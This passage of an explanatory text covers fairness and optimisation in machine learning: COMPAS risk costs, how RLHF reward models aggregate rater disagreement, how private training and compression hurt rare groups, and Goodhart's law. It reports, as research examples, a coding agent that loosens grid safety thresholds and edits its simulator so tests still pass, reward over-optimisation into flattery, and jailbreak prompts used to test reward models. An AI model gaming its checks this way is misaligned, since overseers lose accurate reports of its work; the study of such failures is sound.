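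Chouldechova reports estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. Those ratios imply rating defendants high risk once their chance of reoffending passes a cut-off somewhere between 28% and 6%. In ProPublica's data, 35% of the Black defendants rated low risk and 29% of the white ones were rearrested, so on these costs the average "low-risk" defendant would count as high risk. The data overstate the rearrest rates somewhat, because ProPublica made a mistake in assembling them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the overall two-year rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%, but finds little change in the false positive and false negative rates. The correction lowers the rearrest rates among people rated low risk, but surely not to 6%. If a formula would detain almost everyone, the result probably depends more on whose costs went into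 the ratio than on the defendants.

Some of the disparities in COMPAS were mathematically avoidable. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a high score corresponded to a lower risk for women than for men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. This is the same problem the tablet maker had, and a model that distinguished between women and men could have reduced it.

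The theorems also take the label as given. Here the label is a new arrest, and Suresh and Guttag point out that the police watch minority communities more closely, so the same offence is more likely to lead to an arrest there. If this accounts for part of the gap between 51% and 39%, the true rates of reoffending are closer together than those in the table. A rating that predicts arrest equally well for both groups would then overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit a crime, and no choice of loss or cut-off could correct this.

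### When raters disagree about a chatbot's replies

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they average people's preferences. They show raters two replies to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

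The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and the recorded choices. Each reply has the same score regardless of who rates it, so the formula treats disagreement between raters as random noise around a shared taste.

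Suppose 100 raters compare replies A and B. A is slightly better for 60 of them (a gain of 1 each) and much worse for the other 40 (a loss of 5 each). If everyone votes for the reply that serves them better, A wins 60 to 40. The reward model fits these votes exactly by scoring A higher than B by log(60/40), or about 0.41. But the average effect of choosing A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5, or −1.4. The votes show that 40 people preferred B, but not how strongly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that such comparisons also leave out people's reasons and do not let raters separate what they like from what they think is good for the public.

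The next stage of training can turn this narrow lead into a near-total one. In the standard theory, RLHF multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If A and B start out equally likely, A appears 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as "preference collapse", in which strong optimisation further amplifies majority views. The share of dogs in the earlier image example grew from 80% to 100% in much the same way.

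*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a pooled reward model learns in general. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's inputs, such as who the rater is. One example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

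They proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The winner can therefore depend on which other replies are in the data. Suppose 60 raters rank three replies A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B gets 40 votes against A but all 100 against C, so it wins 70%. The reward model will score B highest, although most raters prefer A to B and A would come first if C were not in the data.

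Collecting more comparisons cannot fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that learns only from such comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, will in some cases rank replies differently from their average benefit. If raters could report how much each reply was worth to them, training on those numbers with squared error would recover the average. This would help the students in the Pell Grant example, but a few people with extreme preferences could then outweigh everyone else. Raters can also sway the result by misreporting what they like.

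The result depends on how people choose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that raters are less consistent when they care less, so that each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example above, the 60 people who gain 1 would then pick A only 73% of the time, while the 40 who lose 5 would almost never pick it. Reply A would get 44% of the votes and lose. This is more reassuring, but a reply that does harm on average can still win. If 70 people gained 1 and 30 lost 5, A would win with 51% of the votes, despite an average effect of −0.8.

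Gölz and colleagues describe the reward model as fitting one "mythical" user to a crowd of real ones, and they calculate how much this can reduce average benefit. Suppose each person provides one comparison and picks a much better reply over a much worse one about 99% of the time. For any training method, there are then cases in which the best possible policy delivers about 2.5 times the average benefit of the policy the method produces. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee, especially when training also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, as it usually does. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a vote, comes close to the theoretical limit. These are worst cases, and they do not show how much benefit existing chatbots lose.

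Hidden context can also come from the instructions that raters receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the reward model isn't told which is which. They tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply and judged replies by the bottom of that range, which penalises replies that rate differently under the raters' different standards. The rate fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

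### Whose preferences the reward models serve

Raters often disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. The raters disagreed on about 85% of the items. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Models tuned on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models tuned on men's, by about 3.4 percentage points.

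The way the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, averaging the ratings by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous items by 0.039. Unanimous items were scarce, so the last figure may partly reflect a lack of data. But averaging and majority vote both leave one label per item, and averaging did much better. If three people rate a reply's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5, the majority verdict is 2, while the average is 3, which keeps some of the third person's objection. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, though its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

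Reward models miss some preferences because raters are never shown the replies that would reveal them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this problem, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to express different values. A grieving person, for example, might prefer a reply that draws on religious faith or one that does not. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 leading language models, answering in English, nearly always gave secular replies that stressed self-expression. Their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Adding raters would not fix this, because they can only choose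 among the replies they are shown, but asking one model for four replies that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

A reward model can also inherit values from the language model it is built on. Developers usually start from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that its values carry over. In one example, the same developer trained two reward models on the same preference data. When the two scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the one built on Google's Gemma to versions of "Love". In the researchers' own training runs, this kind of difference narrowed but did not disappear after 77,000 comparisons. Roughly 100,000 closed it between Llama and Gemma, but not for models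 built on a third family, Qwen. More data does help here, but many developers of open models may not have enough.

Reward models can also match some groups' opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the answers that 60 demographic groups gave in American opinion surveys. Some models matched people better overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Instructing the models to take a particular group's view did not correct the pattern. All seven models date from 2023, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

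A more recent test suggests that the problem persists. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a newer reward model by pairing the same reply with two versions of a prompt that differed only in the race or gender of the person mentioned. The model systematically scored the reply higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Differences in taste cannot justify this result, because the change in the prompt should not have affected the reply's quality.

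*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* surveys proposals to train a separate reward model for each cluster of raters or to estimate each user's preferences from a handful of choices. Both methods work like the tablet's question about eyesight, and they help when the system can give different people different replies. In June 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reported that no widely available model yet used such methods.

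Knowing that raters disagree does not settle which reply to give if everyone must receive the same one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a method designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable replies to one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to state whose preferences define success, since a model can match the overall distribution of opinion and still misrepresent particular groups. For the 100 raters above, developers would report both that 60 prefer reply A and that reply A leaves the other 40 much worse off.

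## Measuring who pays when a model is also made private or small

Developers usually want more than accuracy from a model. A hospital may need one that doesn't reveal its patients' records, and a phone maker may need one that fits in little memory. Suresh and Guttag use these two goals, privacy and compactness, to illustrate learning bias. Both limit how much a model can retain from its training data, and the model usually loses rare patterns first. Overall accuracy may hardly change, because few test examples depend on those patterns.

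### What differential privacy guarantees

Attackers can sometimes recover training records from a finished model. Differential privacy limits this risk with a guarantee about the training procedure. Take two datasets, x and y, that differ in one person's record, and any set S of models that training might produce. The procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

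With a small ε, adding or removing one person's data barely changes which models training is likely to produce, so the model reveals little about that person. Developers usually set δ, a small allowance for failure, below one divided by the number of records. Typical values of ε run from 1 to 10, according to Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They calculate that at ε = 8 a person remains protected unless the attacker can already narrow the candidates to fewer than 18 people.

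### Why private training costs rare examples more

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters by adding up the gradients of a batch of records. A record's gradient is the set of changes that would most quickly reduce the loss on it. DP-SGD inserts two steps before the adjustment:

1. Clipping: it shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit down to that limit, so no record can have more than a set influence.
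2. Noise: it adds random numbers to the sum, large enough to hide whether any one record was present.

Suppose a lender's batch contains nine town borrowers and one rural borrower. One parameter matters only for town borrowers and another only for rural ones. The model already fits town borrowers fairly well, so the change computed from each of their records is 1. It fits rural borrowers badly, so the change computed from the rural record is 12. The lender sets the clipping limit at 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8.

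| Stage | Change to the town parameter | Change to the rural parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 9 | 12 |
| After clipping | 9 | 1 |
| After noise | 9 ± 0.8 | 1 ± 0.8 |

Clipping removes eleven twelfths of the rural correction and none of the town correction. The noise then pushes the rural parameter in the wrong direction in about one batch in ten, but almost never does this to the town parameter.

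Counting the rural record nine times would no longer be a simple fix, because it would give that borrower nine times the permitted influence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) point out in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that the limits DP-SGD enforces do not hold for records that a team has duplicated or given extra weight.

"Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" measured the effect most precisely on images of handwritten digits. The experiment cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A private model with ε = 6.23 still recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s. Clipping gradients without adding noise gave 93% on the 8s, as did adding noise without clipping, so most of the damage came from combining the two. Longer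 training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

The same paper tested private training on four more realistic tasks.

| Task | Training data | Effect of private training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying faces by gender | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces, 500 darker-skinned | Accuracy fell more on darker-skinned faces |
| Classifying tweets as positive or negative | 60,000 in Standard American English, 1,000 in African-American English | Accuracy stayed almost perfect on the first group and fell much more on the second |
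| Classifying photographs of plants and animals | 20,574 in the largest class, 1,119 in the smallest | Accuracy nearly held on large classes and fell on small ones |
| Predicting the next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 users | Accuracy fell for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and rose for those with very small ones |

The results point in the same direction, but group size does not fully explain them. The private model classified reptiles well despite relatively few photographs of them. The tweet result is also weaker evidence about dialect than it appears because, to speed up training, the researchers gave about 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed both the answer and the dialect group.

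A more recent theoretical paper, *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), supports the general explanation. It derives limits on test error that rise with the amount of noise, and finds that rare, atypical data are more vulnerable.

### When tuning shrinks the gap

Early studies usually tuned settings such as the learning rate on an ordinary model and reused them for the private one. Some later work suggested that private training would not widen gaps between groups if developers tuned the private model separately. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on six datasets at ε = 5. With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four datasets. Separate tuning eliminated the added gap on one of the four (predicting rearrest), reduced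 it on another (predicting income), and made no significant difference on the other two, both image datasets. It also improved overall accuracy on all six datasets.

Tuning is therefore worthwhile but not a reliable fix. It also weakens privacy to some extent, because the choice of settings can itself reveal something about the records. Demelius and colleagues found that the effect of private training on the gap between groups also depends on the measure. On the income data, private training widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. On employment data, it widened the gap in AUC but not in accuracy.

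Starting from a model already trained on public data seems to help more. Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind first trained a network on 14 million public images of ordinary objects, then on chest X-rays with DP-SGD. On one set of 224,000 X-rays, the private model reached an AUC of 89.24% at ε = 8, against 89.97% without privacy. Across 20 training runs, they found no systematic increase in disparities by age, sex or race. The differences varied more in small groups but centred on zero. The network already had general visual features, so the private stage had less to learn from each patient. These results don't show that private training from scratch would be equally harmless.

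### Private language models

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, was trained from scratch with differential privacy (ε = 2). In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had it write Wikipedia articles and used software to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.1% of its claims were correct (95% confidence interval 36.4 to 41.9), compared with 50.6% (47.4 to 53.7) for Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model released before the articles were written.

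In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the older GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes through the data. Without privacy protection, the model learned a fact that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass to be learned. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in all. The study did not sort facts by the people they concern, but facts about small communities or rare diseases presumably appear less often in training text and would be among the first that a private model fails to learn.

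Stereotypes are also patterns in the training text, and private training may make a model learn them less strongly. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared the probabilities that Gemma 3 and the privately trained VaultGemma gave to pairs of sentences differing only in a gendered pronoun. Where knowledge of typical occupations could influence the choice, VaultGemma gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability 50.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% for Gemma 3, where 50% is neutral. VaultGemma's lower bias did not reliably extend to text the models wrote.

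Other tests in the same study, which asked models to predict rearrest, were uninformative. The models tended to give the same answer for every defendant. Their accuracy was near 50%, and the measured gap between Black and white defendants was close to zero. Any comparison of groups should guard against this problem, because a model that has learned nothing can show no gap between groups.

### What pruning removed

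Compression reduces the storage and computation a trained model needs. Pruning sets some of the model's parameters to zero, typically those already closest to zero. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 3-bit number only eight, so quantisation rounds the parameters. Going from 16 bits to 3 shrinks a model with three billion parameters from 6 gigabytes to a little over 1.

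In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the parameters reduced overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but errors changed unevenly across groups. In the table, "positive" means the model labelled the face blond.

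| Group | False positive rate, full model | False positive rate, pruned | False negative rate, full model | False negative rate, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.12% | 4.39% | 19.09% | 26.78% |
| Men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 62.65% | 67.92% |
| Older men | 1.12% | 2.25% | 66.87% | 71.53% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the relative change in the false positive rate, which rose by 6% for women, 50% for men and 102% for older men. The starting rates were low, so the 50% rise for men amounts to about five extra mistakes per thousand men who aren't blond. The false negative rate rose more for women (7.7 percentage points) than for men (5.3), but the full model already missed almost two thirds of blond men, which left fewer correct answers that pruning could turn into errors. Total error rose by about a quarter for both sexes. Pruning therefore hurt the rarer group more in false positives,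 but not in every kind of error.

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that careful pruning can remove up to 90% of a model's parameters without making it more biased. The method includes choosing which parameters to remove across the whole network at once and training the model further afterwards.

### Quantised language models across languages

For language models, some of the largest recent losses are in languages other than English. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) quantised two models of about three billion parameters each to 3 bits per parameter with GPTQ, a method that rounds parameters based on sample text. The sample was entirely in English, as is common practice. Thomas measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy per word or word fragment, so a higher value means worse predictions. The table shows how many times higher perplexity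 was after quantisation.

| Language | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Spanish | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| Russian | 2.12 | 2.39 |
| Hindi | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Korean | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Arabic | 4.37 | 3.65 |

On a multiple-choice exam, Qwen lost more of its advantage over guessing in Korean than in English, although its accuracy fell by 22 or 23 points in each. Its score dropped from 64.7% to 41.8% in English and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean. Guessing among four answers would give 25% accuracy, so the model kept about 42% of its advantage in English and 12% in Korean.

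Thomas repaired some of the damage by training a small correction for each language, which adds 0.12% to the parameter count and takes less than 20 minutes on one processor. On Qwen, this reversed 79% of the damage to perplexity in Arabic and 75% in Korean, and the results varied very little across three random seeds. It recovered much less of the lost exam accuracy, averaging 28% across the non-English languages on Qwen and 17% on Llama. Perplexity is also a proxy, and here it makes the repair look more complete than it is. Quantising with sample text in several languages, which *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) evaluates in languages including Swahili and isiXhosa, addresses the cause more directly but requires quantising the model again.

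Milder compression of a larger model may do no disproportionate harm. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found none, and Thomas attributes the difference to its 70-billion-parameter model and gentler rounding. Small models remain vulnerable even at 4 bits. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), English scores fell by at most 5.4%, while Qwen 3.5 4B dropped to 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba on a test where guessing would earn 10%. The pattern differed between the Qwen and Gemma families, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

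Effects on social bias are harder to predict. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often models predicted a favourable outcome for different groups. For one Llama model, the gap between groups was 6.1 before quantisation. It fell to 0.2 with one 4-bit method and rose to 13.8 with the 8-bit version of the same method, although 8 bits preserve more of the original model. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), most combinations of model and method reduced fairness, and keeping the most important parameters at full precision limited the damage. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, instead changed the objective by adding a penalty for unequal treatment of groups to the error that quantisation minimises. The resulting models were less biased than the uncompressed ones on their tests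 and kept at least 90% of the original accuracy, which may not be enough for some uses.

### Running the comparison

Since the damage varies with the model, the method and the measure, a developer has to test the particular system:

1. Train it with and without the second goal. Keep the data and architecture the same, but tune each version separately.
2. Compute the cost for each group, which is its accuracy without the second goal minus its average accuracy with it, and compare these costs. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) defines the "privacy cost gap" between two groups this way, and the same subtraction works for compression.
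3. Report false positives and false negatives separately, in percentage points as well as relative changes, and check that both versions beat guessing in every group.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models at each level of compression.
5. Give the number of test examples and a confidence interval for every group.

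The first step can be impossible for outsiders. VaultGemma, for example, has no non-private counterpart with the same size and training data. Gemma 3 matches its size but belongs to a later generation, and the Gemma 2 model that shares its training data is twice as large. Some of the difference in factual accuracy between VaultGemma and these models may therefore not be due to privacy.

Accuracy is harder to measure precisely for small groups. The face experiment by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had 5,000 test images with the same split as the training data, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people. If a model classifies 80% of those 83 correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about 9 percentage points either way, compared with 1 point for the lighter-skinned faces. Training more models with different seeds doesn't narrow this interval, because they are all tested on the same 83 images.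 Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 1,500 test images of darker-skinned people.

Comparing the two versions image by image makes better use of a small sample. Suppose the private model gets 10 of the 83 faces wrong that the ordinary model got right, and gets 2 right that the ordinary model got wrong. The net loss is 8 faces, or 9.6 percentage points of accuracy, with an interval of roughly 2 to 18 points. The developer can conclude that private training probably hurt accuracy for this group, but the interval is too wide to show by how much.

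A similar comparison works when nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) takes many full-size models and many pruned ones, finds each set's most common answer for each image, and lists the images where the two answers differ. On the celebrity photographs, Hooker and colleagues found that removing 30% of the parameters changed the most common answer for 555 images, while overall accuracy rose by 0.02 points. A reviewer can look through 555 images by hand to see who is in them.

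## Predicting what happens when a proxy is optimised hard

A proxy can track its target closely in past data because nobody was trying hard to raise it. Suppose a company finds that customers gave better ratings to longer support replies. Its staff wrote more when they had more to explain, so length was a fair sign of quality. A chatbot rewarded for length can write longer replies that add nothing. The company could not have predicted this from its old records, because they contain hardly any long, empty replies.

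The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing that statistical patterns tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them in order to control something. Goodhart's law is better known in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where "target" means the number people pursue, in other words the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

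- Regressional: choosing high proxy scores also chooses lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, which yields tall players but not the best ones.
- Extremal: the highest scores lie outside the range in which the relationship held. A wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings stop tracking the damage a storm does.
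- Causal: the act of raising the proxy breaks its link to the target. A teacher who alters grades raises the grades without any learning.
- Adversarial: people with other aims exploit the proxy. In a story from colonial India, which may be a legend, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Several of these can operate at once. Finding out which one dominates is still useful, because a score inflated by luck needs a different response from one that no longer tracks its target.

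### When to discount the score

A company generates many replies to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let V be a reply's true value and E the error in its score, so that the proxy is P = V + E. Suppose V and E are independent, both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and both have the same variance. The expected value of a reply with score p is then

p × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = p/2

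The table shows what happens on average as the company chooses from more replies, in standard deviations of true value.

| Replies to choose from | Proxy score of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the apparent gain is luck, however many replies there are, so the company should expect half the improvement that the scores indicate. It should still pick the reply with the highest score, because the true value keeps rising with more replies and the company can't choose any better with this information.

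A discount can also change which reply ranks first if some scores are noisier than others. A reply that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 2. One that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 3/1.25, or 2.4, so it is the better choice.

This reassuring result depends on very large errors being very rare. Suppose instead that the scores are exact, except that one reply in 1,000 triggers a software fault, unrelated to quality, that adds 100 points. With 10 replies to choose from, the highest-scoring one has an average true value of about 1.5. With 100, the average rises to 2.3. With 1,000, it drops to about 1.4, because the highest-scoring reply is usually one whose score the fault has raised.

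El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between proxy and goal, meaning how often extreme errors occur. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimising is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which optimisation stays useful because the goal has a heavier tail than the error. A proxy's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what happens when it is optimised hard. Reading the highest-scoring outputs by hand is more informative, because large errors collect there.

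### When to stop

Suppose the replies of a company's chatbot vary in agreeableness, a, and their true value is 4a − a². A little agreeableness makes a reply pleasant to read, but too much turns it into flattery. The company adopted 4a as its proxy because past replies all had low values of a, where more agreeableness was better.

| Agreeableness, a | Proxy, 4a | True value, 4a − a² |
|---|---|---|
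| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 |

The slope of the true value is 4 − 2a, so it peaks at a = 2. By a = 4 the whole gain has gone, and beyond that the chatbot is worse than when training began. Discounting the scores would not help. Halving every score leaves the order of the replies unchanged, and the halved scores would still predict a gain of 10 at a = 5, where the chatbot is already worse than at the start. The company has to stop at a = 2, which it can find only by measuring true value separately.

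To tell the two patterns apart, a team should measure the target's value at several levels of optimisation. If the error is independent and bell-shaped, each extra point of proxy adds the same fraction of a point of value, so the team should discount the proxy's gains. In this example, equal steps of 4 in the proxy change value by 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, so the team should stop optimising after the second step. If the team measured only at a = 1, it would conclude that the proxy overstates gains by a third and that optimising further is safe.

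### Leaving out part of what people value

Objectives commonly omit things that are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates the danger with a content platform whose total value is the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designers reward the system only for advertising revenue and engagement quality.

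Suppose revenue and quality both start at 3 and rise together, while diversity and well-being share whatever room remains.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The platform improves at first because revenue and quality were too low. It then gives up more and more diversity and well-being for ever smaller gains. The loss stops at 14.1 only because, under this particular constraint, pushing an amount below zero frees no further room.

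Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers cases where value can keep falling as a proxy is optimised. In their model, the world has a set of attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Every attribute uses limited resources and has a minimum level. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the system raises the proxy as far as resources allow. The system will eventually push total value below any given level u if two further conditions hold. The minimum level of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and the states that are both feasible and worth at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or unacceptable.

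The proof takes four steps:

1. Consider every feasible state worth at least u. Because these states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score.
2. Starting from that state, take a little away from an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on a rewarded one.
3. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u.
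4. A system that pushes the proxy to its limit will pass that score too, and so will end up below u.

The prediction that omitting an attribute from the proxy causes harm depends mainly on compactness. Suppose a platform has only two attributes, revenue r and well-being w, whose sum can be at most 10, and people value them at exactly r + w. The system could then swap a million units of well-being for a million units of revenue and total value would still be 10, so leaving well-being out of the proxy would do no harm. People's values are rarely like that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a form of diminishing returns is enough for compactness. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resources spent on it must add less value, with the added value tending towards zero.

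The floor matters in the second step because there must be something left to take away. If a law or a fixed quota keeps well-being at a tolerable level, the theorem no longer guarantees disaster. The theorem also doesn't specify how soon the decline begins, so a weak recommender system might never reach that point.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to any fixed objective that judges a highly capable system by outcomes alone. In its example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid these strategies once they had seen them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

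Their theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain. This is roughly the bits needed to single out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable. For the coding agent, they suggest this could mean terabytes multiplied by millions or billions. The result assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, which is far from true of blackouts. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays enormous. That argument also assumes that similar outcomes are attainable or unattainable together, so the size of the requirement is much less certain than the direction of the effect. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, that even a proxy containing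 little information can improve on the starting point if something limits how hard the system pursues it.

### Over-optimising a reward model

In one mild, well-known case of over-optimisation, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT language model too hard against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then steered every story it was given towards a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. The test used only fiction prompts.

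Dharna and colleagues think that the human labellers had consistently rated wedding stories as very positive. Christiano suggested that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Either way, a small advantage in reward would have been enough, because RLHF multiplies each text's probability by e^(βr), which magnifies small differences in the reward r when β is large. Suppose a wedding scores 0.99, a family reunion 0.95, and the two endings start out equally likely. The wedding becomes 1.5 times as likely as the reunion at β = 10 and 55 times as likely at β = 100. The reward model correctly scored weddings as happy but did not measure whether a wedding suited the story, so this is also a case of an omitted value.

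Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such failures develop. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then used those labels to train and check smaller proxy reward models. When they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

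They measured optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far a model's distribution of replies has moved from where it started. Picking the best of n replies gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

- Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

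In these formulas, α and β are constants fitted to the data: α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss. The best-of-n formula has the same form as the flattery curve, where α = 4 and β = 1. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

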